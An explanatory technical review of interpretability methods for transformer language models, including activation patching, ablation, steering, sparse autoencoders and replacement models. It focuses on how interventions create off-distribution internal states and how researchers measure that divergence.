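# Off-distribution internal activations in tests of replacement models and patched circuits

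## Internal states, interventions and stand-in models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Training sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, and nobody specifies what each one is for. Researchers therefore guess what some part of the network does and test the guess by interfering with that part. They overwrite the values it computes, delete them, shift them in some direction, or replace the whole part with a simpler model whose workings a person can read. They count the result as evidence for the guess if it correctly predicted whether and how the output would change.

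On ordinary text, the vectors inside a network occupy only a small part of the space available to them. Tests of replacement models and patched circuits insert values into the middle of the network, and these can fall outside that part. The remaining layers then compute on values that no ordinary text would produce, which researchers call off-distribution activations. Judging such a test requires knowing how far it took the network outside its usual range, and whether the network's behaviour there is related to its behaviour on ordinary text.

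### A forward pass as a chain of states

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The pass starts by looking up a vector for each token. From there on, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current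 one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. With $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as

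$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

Each part also rescales, or normalises, the vector before using it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

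*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 residual-stream vectors, one per layer and position, not counting the outputs of individual heads or MLPs. Each of these vectors is an internal state, or activation.

Two facts about this chain make the experiments possible. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can remove or replace one term and leave the others alone. Each layer also computes only from the vectors it receives, so it applies the same arithmetic whether the model produced those vectors from text or a researcher inserted them.

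### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching means running the network on a base input while replacing part of its internal state with the value from a source input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask how a model completes the base input "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They would first run the model on the source input, "The Louvre is in", and save its internal states. Then they would run it on the base input, overwrite the output of one MLP with the value saved from the Louvre run, and measure the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating this at every layer shows where a patch moves the answer toward "Paris", and those layers carry information about which landmark the sentence names.

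The choice of source fixes the question. A patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, and a patch between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate what determines the attribute it retrieves. To put a number on the effect, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

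$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it carried the source behaviour over in full.

*PatchLens* (2026) takes an unchanged output after patching to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. This is often right, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe an exception. If a component C needs correct values from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, even though A is part of the mechanism. They therefore distinguish the two directions of patching. Copying a state from a prompt that elicits the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary.

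Researchers can patch part of a vector, either a single coordinate or the component in a chosen subspace, and keep the rest of the base state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of subspace. It keeps the network's weights fixed and searches, by training, for a subspace where patching makes the output follow a variable in the researcher's hypothesis, such as the country a landmark is in.

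Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, with its mean over a dataset, or with its value on another input. Researchers use it to show that a component is needed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If a researcher zeroes the head's output, the neuron loses half of its input and the prediction fails. Replacing an output with its value on another input is also a form of patching. Zeros and means remove everything the component carried, while a patch from a closely matched sentence changes only what differs between the two sentences. Zero is also not a neutral value for a component that normally outputs something else.

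In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average state on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies this idea to a direction that separates two languages, to test whether the direction controls the language a model commits to. The strengths range from 0 to 30, where 1 is the average distance between the two languages along that direction. The paper also ablates the direction by subtracting each state's component along it. As a control, it adds random vectors of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction might disrupt the model. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction causally influences behaviour. Developers also use steering to control models.

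### Circuits, sparse features and replacement models

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers claim carries out a task. The head and the neuron in the Nobel example form a small circuit. A well-known real one is a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". To confirm a circuit, researchers usually patch every component outside it with values from other prompts and check that the network still performs the task. This intervention is much larger than patching a single MLP, since it may overwrite most of the network at once.

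Heads and MLPs are coarse units that play many unrelated roles, and single neurons often respond to a mixture of concepts as well. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt at finer ones. An SAE is a separate model that researchers train to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of a very large stock:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. The state at the word "Colosseum" might come out as a landmark feature plus a feature for ancient Rome plus a few dozen others. Researchers use the result as a vocabulary for what a state represents. Whether the vocabulary is the right one is a further matter, and the usual test is again an intervention: put the rebuilt vector back in place of the original, or change one feature, and see what the network does.

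A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder is wider than the MLP it imitates, but only a small fraction of its features are active at a time. In the Nobel example, a good transcoder would add nearly the same vector to the residual stream as the MLP does, using one or two features with a clear meaning, such as "Nobel followed by Peace". That makes it possible to trace a circuit through an MLP, whose thousands of neurons are otherwise hard to interpret. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

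Once every MLP has such an imitation, researchers can build a replacement model, which is the original network with some parts swapped for the more interpretable approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for an 18-layer language model, replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and leaving attention unchanged. Their largest version chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model, which freezes attention and adds the approximation errors back in so that its outputs match the original's exactly.

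Ameisen and colleagues warn that two models whose outputs match exactly may still produce them by different mechanisms. The word "faithfulness" can refer to a match in outputs or a match in mechanisms, so a claim that a circuit or replacement model is faithful means little unless it specifies which.

### Realistic text and realistic states

An older form of patching departs from ordinary text at the input, by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words to spoil the model's answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a different real word, and found that the two methods identified different attention heads as important in GPT-2 small. Under noise, one head that normally helps with the John-and-Mary task appeared to do harm. They suspected that noise pushes the network's internal activations off distribution, though they called their evidence tentative. They recommended the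 word swap because both prompts are then ordinary sentences.

The recommendation is sensible, but it only makes the inputs realistic. A test that uses only realistic text can still feed a later layer a vector that no text produces, because the researcher changes activations partway through the network. For example, suppose a network's state at the last token has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the city in question is Rome, and the second is 1 when the country is Italy. "The Colosseum is in" produces (1,1) and "The Louvre is in" produces (0,0). If a researcher patches the first coordinate from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, the later layers receive (1,0), or Rome without Italy, which neither sentence produced. Some other text might produce it, such as one about Rome in the US state of Georgia, so whether the state is off-distribution depends on the texts used for comparison. A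 state is natural if the unmodified network computes it on an input from a stated reference distribution, and off-distribution if it is absent from the natural states or very rare among them.

Replacement models also produce off-distribution internal states, even without patching. The imitation of an early MLP returns a slightly wrong vector, which becomes part of the input to the imitations of later MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder only on states from the original network, and they note that running the replacement model gives the transcoder "off-distribution" inputs.

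Whether a state is natural is one question. Whether a result from that state bears on the network's ordinary behaviour is another, and the invented network shows why they need separate answers. Suppose its score for "Rome" is simply the first coordinate. The patched state (1,0) then scores 1, and the researcher concludes that the first coordinate settles the answer, which is also true of ordinary sentences. Now suppose instead that the score is the second coordinate plus the output of a unit that is active only when the first coordinate exceeds the second. On both sentences the unit outputs zero, and the second coordinate does all the work. On (1,0) the unit switches on, the score is again 1, and the researcher draws the same conclusion, this time wrongly. The patched state was exactly as unnatural in both networks. (The reverse patch, which gives (0,1), would tell them apart: the first network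 scores it 0 and the second scores it 1.)

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under certain assumptions that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and added noise all kept the states of Google's Gemma 3 within their natural range of variation. These results are compatible because the proof concerns exact matches, and the states that prompts can produce are so sparse in a continuous space that almost any small change misses all of them. The Gemma measurement covers only whether the altered states stayed close to the normal ones in direction and length, and how to measure that distance is a separate problem.

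*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common intervention methods produce internal states outside the network's natural distribution. The paper does not conclude that the methods are invalid, and argues that whether these states do harm depends on what the researcher claims. They are a bigger problem for a claim about how the network normally computes its answer than for a claim that a certain vector changes the answer.

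*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows that steering can change a model's answer without recreating the state that the model itself has at the steered layer when it performs the task. The experiments covered one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between a run without the task and a run with it, and they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the correct run's states at all remaining layers. Scaled down to the natural size, the same vectors did almost nothing, and transplanting the real state at that one layer produced less than 2% of the effect. The researchers picked these two settings for their strong steering effects, so the results don't establish how common the pattern is.

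## What makes an internal state unnatural, and how the distance is measured

A researcher who calls a patched state unnatural may mean that it lacks one of three properties. A state is *reachable* if some prompt produces it exactly. It is *typical* if it resembles the states that a stated set of texts commonly produces. It is *functionally normal* if the later layers process it the way they process states from ordinary text.

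### Three standards that come apart

Suppose we add a random vector to the model's state at the last token of "The Colosseum is in", and the vector is a millionth as long as the state. Under the assumptions of Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's proof about steered states, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. Yet it is still typical by any practical measure, and the model will still answer "Rome". In contrast, a prompt of random characters produces states that are reachable by definition but not typical of English prose.

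A large push along a direction that the later layers ignore (part of what Grant and colleagues call the behavioural null space) produces a state that is neither reachable nor typical, but leaves the output unchanged. A state that looks typical but isn't functionally normal is more worrying. For example, a unit in a later layer might switch on only when one coordinate passes 3, in a network where ordinary text never takes that coordinate beyond 2.99. Setting the coordinate to 3.01 would hardly move the state, but it would start a computation that ordinary text never starts.

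Reachability is too strict to be very useful, since almost every intervention fails it, including harmless ones. Functional normality is closest to what a researcher wants to know, but checking it fully requires knowing how the later layers work, which is usually what the experiment is meant to find out. In practice, researchers measure typicality as a proxy.

### Typical of what?

Whether an internal state counts as natural depends on the set of states it is compared with. Suppose a patch is meant to turn a "Rome" state into a "Paris" state, but the result matches a state that the network computes for "Madrid". The patched state is natural relative to all text but unnatural relative to "Paris" sentences. Grant and colleagues use the narrower comparison in their formal definition, which counts a state meant for one class as divergent if it falls outside the natural states of that class. This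 definition suits a test of whether some subspace encodes the city, but not a test of the claim that the network never produces such vectors on natural text.

A narrow reference set also makes ordinary states look unnatural. Short sentences about landmarks produce states that vary little in most directions, so the state from a recipe would lie far from all of them. And a reference set can leave states out by design. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled a billion tokens of web text and trained a diffusion model to generate residual-stream states like those the text produced. They excluded only the states at the marker that opens each document. The network computes a state at that marker whenever it reads a document, but a patch that restored such a state exactly could still score as unnatural under their distribution.

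Then there is the question of how much of the network to compare at once. Even a single vector can combine values that are natural only apart, like Rome without Italy. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that reads four numbers and computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

where the sign of $y$ decides the answer. On every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. One natural state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with $y = 1$, and another is (3, 3, −1, −1), with $y = -1$. Patching only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$. The answer flips to that of the source, as if $h_2$ carried it. A check of each coordinate would find nothing wrong, because 1 and 3 are both ordinary values. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in real networks, but the example shows why a check has to look at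 combinations.

The same holds across positions and layers. Suppose we run the network on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite the layer-10 vector at "Colosseum" with the layer-10 vector at "Louvre" from the other sentence. The inserted vector is natural, since the network computed it on real text. But the vectors at "is" and "in" already contain information about the Colosseum from earlier layers, and from layer 11 on, attention combines them with a vector about the Louvre. Overwriting every position at layer 10 would remove the conflict, because the later layers would receive a complete set of states from a single run.

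Measuring the naturalness of the whole set is hardly practical. The residual-stream vectors of the ten-token Gaperon prompt contain about 1.3 million numbers in total, and a covariance matrix for them would have more than a trillion entries. Luo and colleagues model the state at one token at a time, and most sparse autoencoders do the same. Every patched vector can therefore be typical by these measures even if the network never produces those vectors together.

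### Neighbours, plots and clouds

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest natural state in a sample $h_1, \dots, h_N$:

$$d(a) = \min_i \lVert a - h_i \rVert.$$

Grant and colleagues measure how far altered states are from natural ones using straight-line distance and the angle between vectors. They also compute a version that pairs each altered state with its own natural state, so that many altered states can't all be matched to the same natural one.

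Interpreting a nearest-state distance requires knowing how far apart natural states are from each other. If 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two natural states are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 91$ apart, but the average of all natural states is only about 64 from each of them. By nearest-state distance, the average is therefore more natural than any real state, although the network essentially never computes it. This is a problem for using the measure to vet mean ablation. Real activations are correlated and form clusters, which brings neighbours closer together, so the size of the effect has to be checked layer by layer.

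Distance to a sample also can't distinguish a state that no text produces from one that few texts produce. A passage in a language missing from the sample, or a long string of digits, may produce activations far from any in the sample even though the network is processing it normally. A sensible control is to measure the same distance for real but unusual text and check whether the patched states lie farther out.

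Many papers use a plot instead. Principal component analysis finds the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting $u_1^\top(a - m)$ against $u_2^\top(a - m)$, where $m$ is the mean, projects each vector $a$ onto the top two directions. Grant and colleagues compute the directions from the natural and altered states combined, so a large shift between the two groups can show up as a direction of its own. Separation in the plot shows that the states differ, but overlap is only weak evidence that they match, since the plot discards 4,094 of 4,096 dimensions. Luo and colleagues found that generated states for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked nearly indistinguishable from real ones in such a plot after about 20 sampling steps. But even samples made with 1,000 steps scored 5.93 on a numerical distance, compared with 2.60 for two sets of real states. Grant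 and colleagues also note that the layer with the lowest numerical divergence was not necessarily the one whose plot looked least divergent.

The number they rely on is the Earth Mover's Distance, which compares whole sets. Imagine the natural states as piles of earth and the altered states as holes of the same total volume. The distance is the least work that fills the holes:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert,$$

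where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the earth that travels from natural state $h_i$ to altered state $\hat{h}_j$. Two finite samples from the same source never coincide, so even natural states have a positive distance from other natural states. Grant and colleagues therefore compute a baseline between one natural sample and another, made up of the very states that the interventions were supposed to imitate. For mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS alike, the altered states were farther away than the baseline.

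Measurements by Luo and colleagues show why such a baseline is needed. They use the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SAE reconstructions were 1.99 from real states, about nine times the baseline distance of 0.22 between two samples of real states. In the 8-billion model, the baseline was 2.60. Comparing raw distances across the two models would therefore make the smaller model's reconstructions look more natural than the larger model's real states.

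The Earth Mover's Distance compares whole sets of states, so a few extreme cases can have little effect on it. If 10 states in 1,000 move by 50 units and the rest stay put, the distance rises by at most 0.5. It also doesn't measure whether each state matches its input. If an intervention gave every "Rome" sentence a real "Paris" state and every "Paris" sentence a real "Rome" state, the two sets would be identical and the distance would be zero.

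### Mahalanobis distance and the dimensional trap

A shift of one unit is trivial along a direction where natural states vary by ten and enormous where they vary by a hundredth. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-m)^\top S^{-1}(a-m)},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the natural states and $S$ their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ counts each direction in units of its natural spread. Suppose two coordinates each have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first has $D \approx 1$ and the second $D \approx 14$, because the two coordinates almost never move in opposite directions. This is the kind of broken combination that a coordinate-by-coordinate check overlooks.

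The formula fails if natural states have no spread in some direction, since $S$ then has no inverse. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), which covers methods for spotting defects in images, describes the usual repair, which is to add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the identity matrix to $S$, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in that case. Whether the measure then detects an unnatural state can depend on this arbitrary constant. In Grant and colleagues' cancellation example, $h_1 - h_2$ never varies, so the patch's violation of that rule adds $2/\varepsilon$ to $D^2$, which is 200 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but only 2 with $\varepsilon = 1$. This problem arises in practice because 2,000 sampled states (the largest sample Grant and colleagues describe for their three methods) leave more than half of 4,096 directions with no measured spread.

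Even with unlimited data, there is a trap in reading $D$ as a number of standard deviations. After the rescaling, $D^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared coordinates, where $d$ is the dimension, and each of them averages 1 over the natural states. So $D^2$ averages $d$. If the states are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, a fact that *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) applies to image patches after reducing them to a limited number of principal components. In 4,096 dimensions a typical natural state has $D \approx 64$, and about 95% of natural states fall between 62.6 and 65.4. A threshold of 2, quite reasonable in one dimension, goes wrong almost at once as dimensions are added:

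| Dimensions | Typical $D$ of a natural state | Natural states with $D > 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | all, for practical purposes |

Dividing $D$ by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the typical value back to 1, but keeping the threshold at 2 then causes the opposite failure, because a typical state would have to move about 111 standard deviations along a single direction to exceed it. A better threshold is a percentile of $D$ on natural states not used to estimate $m$ and $S$. Even then, under the Gaussian assumption, a typical state can move nearly 15 standard deviations along one direction before it passes the 99th percentile, because $D$ also includes ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions. An intervention confined to one direction or a small subspace needs a separate check within it.

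The cutoff should also have a lower end, because a Gaussian source in 4,096 dimensions would practically never produce a state near the mean, where $D = 0$.

### The divergence check in reward-lens

At least one software library, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), uses this measure to issue automatic warnings. The library provides tools for studying reward models, which are language models that score a response instead of continuing it. Its "divergence-aware patching" module, which Nadaf based on Grant and colleagues' paper, fits a separate Gaussian to the natural outputs of each component. When a researcher patches a component, the module computes $D$ for the new activation and flags it if $D$ exceeds a default of 2 "in $\sigma$ units". The formula in Nadaf's paper does not divide by dimension, and neither the paper nor the package page mentions any normalisation. One of the two models Nadaf tests,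 Skywork, has states 4,096 numbers wide.

If the code follows the formula, the default flags virtually every activation, patched or not. The module labels a flagged patch "harmless" if it changes the reward gap between two responses by less than a tenth, and "pernicious" otherwise. The reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and the module warns about any run that scores below 0.7. With everything flagged, distance no longer affects the score, which depends only on how many components have large effects. In a scan of 64 components, the number in Nadaf's patching experiments, 20 with large effects would trigger a warning, so an experiment would look unreliable because it had found many important components.

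The code might contain a normalisation that the documentation leaves out. Nadaf reports no distances for unpatched activations. If they are around 64 on held-out text, the default threshold is unusable as it stands. Anyone using the library can measure these distances in a few minutes and set the threshold from the result.

### Curved sets and sensitive directions

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the natural states lie on a curve. Suppose they form a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. The mean is the empty centre, which gets $D = 0$, while every natural state gets $D = \sqrt{2}$. A Gaussian can only describe an ellipsoidal cloud, so it treats the centre as the most typical point. Nearest-state distance correctly places the centre one unit from any natural state. Grant and colleagues also use local principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a natural state's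 close neighbours vary and measures the altered state's perpendicular distance from them. On the circle, the neighbours vary along the edge, so the centre is again one unit away. This method needs enough close neighbours to show the curve's direction, which a few hundred samples in 4,096 dimensions may not supply.

None of these distances uses the later layers. A small shift $\delta$ changes a later quantity $f$, such as the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", by roughly $\nabla f(a)^\top \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla f$ gives the sensitivity of $f$ to each coordinate. Suppose natural states have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, and the later layers amplify changes along it a thousandfold. A shift of 0.05 in that direction is five standard deviations and changes the logit gap by 50. But it raises a typical $D$ only from 64 to about 64.2, well inside the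 natural range, and it would change ordinary distance even less.

A more direct approach is to insert the altered states and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. Luo and colleagues did this with SAE reconstructions at nearly every position in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the loss rose by about 0.20. This measure includes the later layers' response, but it doesn't distinguish unnatural states from ones that are wrong for the text. Giving every token a natural state from an unrelated sentence would raise the loss far more.

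## How patching mixes two real states into an unreal one

Activation patching takes activations from an ordinary run of the network on one input and inserts them into a run on another. The resulting state is unnatural because part of it comes from one input and the rest from the other. How unnatural it is depends on how much of the state the researcher copies and how different the two inputs are.

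### Copying a whole vector

Suppose a researcher patches the output of one attention head in layer 10, at the last token, from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in". Activations before that point are unchanged. The head's output is added to the residual stream, which after layer 10 contains one term from the Louvre run and many from the Colosseum run. Each term occurs in a normal run, but neither sentence produces their sum.

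Copying the complete residual-stream vector at that position would avoid this, and the conflict would then be with the vectors at the other positions.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the mixing affects the measured importance of a component. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output score when the component has its value from input $m$ and everything that bypasses the component comes from input $r$. With a source $s$ and a base $b$ there are four possible runs, and only $Y(s,s)$ and $Y(b,b)$ are ordinary. The interaction is

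$$I = Y(s,s) - Y(b,s) - Y(s,b) + Y(b,b).$$

If the component's effect adds to the effect of everything else, $I$ is zero, and patching the source value into the base run gives the same estimate of the component's effect as patching the base value into the source run. If a behaviour needs both the component and something outside it, $Y(s,s) = 1$ and the other three scores are 0, so $I = 1$. Patching into the base run then suggests that the component has no effect, while patching into the source run suggests that it accounts for the whole behaviour.

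The four residual-stream vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. One side is $\delta_M$, the difference between the component's two outputs, and the other is $\delta_R$, the difference in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|I| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_R \rVert \, K,$$

where $K$ is the largest curvature of the output score over the parallelogram. Each mixed corner is $\delta_M$ away from one ordinary state and $\delta_R$ away from the other, so a pair of similar inputs keeps the mixture near natural states and also keeps the interaction small.

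Their experiments fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction of patching and compared the two rankings. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. In the John-and-Mary task, it was 0.919 when the two names were swapped in the source input, but 0.509 when all the names were replaced with unrelated ones. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15, so the two rankings were only weakly related.

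A large interaction means that the patching result depends on what the mixture does. It doesn't prove that the mixed states are unnatural, since a network can combine two signals in this way on ordinary text. Researchers often benchmark circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace, so a mixture of two runs usually has no unexpected effect. A method can therefore do well on these models without having shown that it can handle mixtures in a trained network.

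### From random noise to matched words

Researchers did not always use similar inputs. In their 2022 study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues used a single prompt and created the second run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its subject, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. They then restored saved values from the clean run to find which ones brought back the right answer. This mixes a real state with one that is unreal from the first layer on.

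In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the key word with a similar one of the same token length. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. With noise, the effect peaked in the early-to-middle layers, at two to five times the height of the peak with a word swap. The higher peak alone does not indicate a malfunction. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the word swap gave the sharper result, by a factor of up to four.

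The evidence that noise disturbs the network abnormally comes from the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, with noise added to the second "John". The helpful head that appeared harmful under noise is in the first layer. It normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, but under noise this attention largely disappeared. Since the patch restored the head's normal output, the apparent harm presumably came from how later layers combined that output with the rest of the noised activations.

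Zhang and Nanda also looked at the name movers, heads that copy whichever name they attend to into the answer. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When "Mary" replaced the second "John", the pattern was the same with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This is less clearly a breakdown, because if the noise has hidden which name came twice, even a head that works properly would have no information favoring either name. Putting a real third name in that place, as in "John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", would remove the same information without noise and would be a good control.

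The last piece of evidence is harder to dismiss. The name movers depend heavily on a group of earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Restoring the clean outputs of those earlier heads fully restored the logit difference after a word swap (to 1.04, where 1 is the clean value), but restored only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise evidently also reached the name movers by other routes. This still falls short of showing that a later layer received a kind of vector it could not process, and Zhang and Nanda were right to call their evidence tentative.

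Researchers have mostly switched from noise to matched words, partly for practical reasons. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise "has not been used much recently", especially because it sometimes fails to corrupt anything, since the model can recover the right answer at a slightly lower noise level. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) mentions that noise also takes more computation. Meng and colleagues averaged over 10 draws of noise, while a word swap needs only one forward pass per patch.

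Newer tools build this practice in. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can generate the second prompt automatically by replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, after checking that the replacement is still a single token. *PatchLens* presents patching to non-experts with a pair of minimally different prompts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that output mathematical formulas, chooses its patches specifically to avoid the shifts that noise and zeros cause. However, *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses the older method, adding noise at three standard deviations.

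### Copying one coordinate

Patching part of a vector makes the mixing easier to analyse, because it happens within a single state. Grant and colleagues start with natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source state $c + u$ and a base state $c + v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. Patching the first coordinate gives

$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2.$$

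The patched state is outside the disc whenever this sum exceeds $r^2$. In the worst case, the source is at the right-hand edge, $u = (r, 0)$, and the base is at the top, $v = (0, r)$. The patch combines them into $(r, r)$, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is the maximum because neither coordinate can exceed $r$.

If every patch between natural states gives another natural state, the set of natural states must be a Cartesian product, meaning that it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. In two dimensions, if the first coordinate has the value $t_1$ in one natural state and the second has the value $t_2$ in another, then patching $t_1$ into the second state produces $(t_1, t_2)$, which must also be natural. Repeating the step for further coordinates extends this to any number of dimensions. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight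 line between any two of its points, each coordinate's values form an interval and the set is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues state in their main text that patching always stays within a set of real states only when the set is a box aligned with the axes, but their theorem shows that this holds only for convex sets. For example, the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) do not form a convex set, yet patching between them always gives one of the four. Patching can leave a square standing on its corner, since combining its right-hand corner (1,0) with its top corner (0,1) can give (1,1), which lies outside the square.

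The theorem guarantees that some pair of natural states produces an unnatural one, but it doesn't determine how many pairs do so or how far the result lies from the natural states. If states fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks source and base at random, about 9.5% of single-coordinate patches fall outside the disc. In a ball of 4,096 dimensions, patching half the coordinates puts nearly half of the results outside, but typically by less than 1% of the radius. A patched state can therefore be strictly outside the natural set but too close to it for the difference to matter.

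Patching causes a more serious problem when coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates again have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99, patching one of them from a randomly chosen state destroys the correlation. The typical gap between them grows tenfold, and the typical Mahalanobis distance rises from 1.4 to about 10. Similar inputs help here as well, because the patch changes little if source and base have similar values in the patched coordinate.

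### Copying a learned subspace

Networks rarely store a concept in a single coordinate, so researchers often patch a subspace. Let $h_b$ be the base state and $h_s$ the source state, each with $d$ numbers. The $k$ columns of the matrix $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The patched state is

$$\hat{h} = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Multiplying the difference $h_s - h_b$ by $P^\top$ measures how much of it lies along each of the $k$ chosen directions, and multiplying by $P$ turns those measurements back into a vector of $d$ numbers. The patch adds this vector to the base state, so the result matches the source inside the subspace and the base in every direction orthogonal to it. If $P$ has a single column with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the formula patches one coordinate, and if the subspace is the whole space, it returns $h_s$.

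*In-Context Algebra* (2025) writes the same operation in the form $Wh_s + (I - W)h_b$, with $W = PP^\top$. It builds the directions from a series of reflections, which keeps them perpendicular during training. Grant and colleagues use a more general form that doesn't require perpendicular directions.

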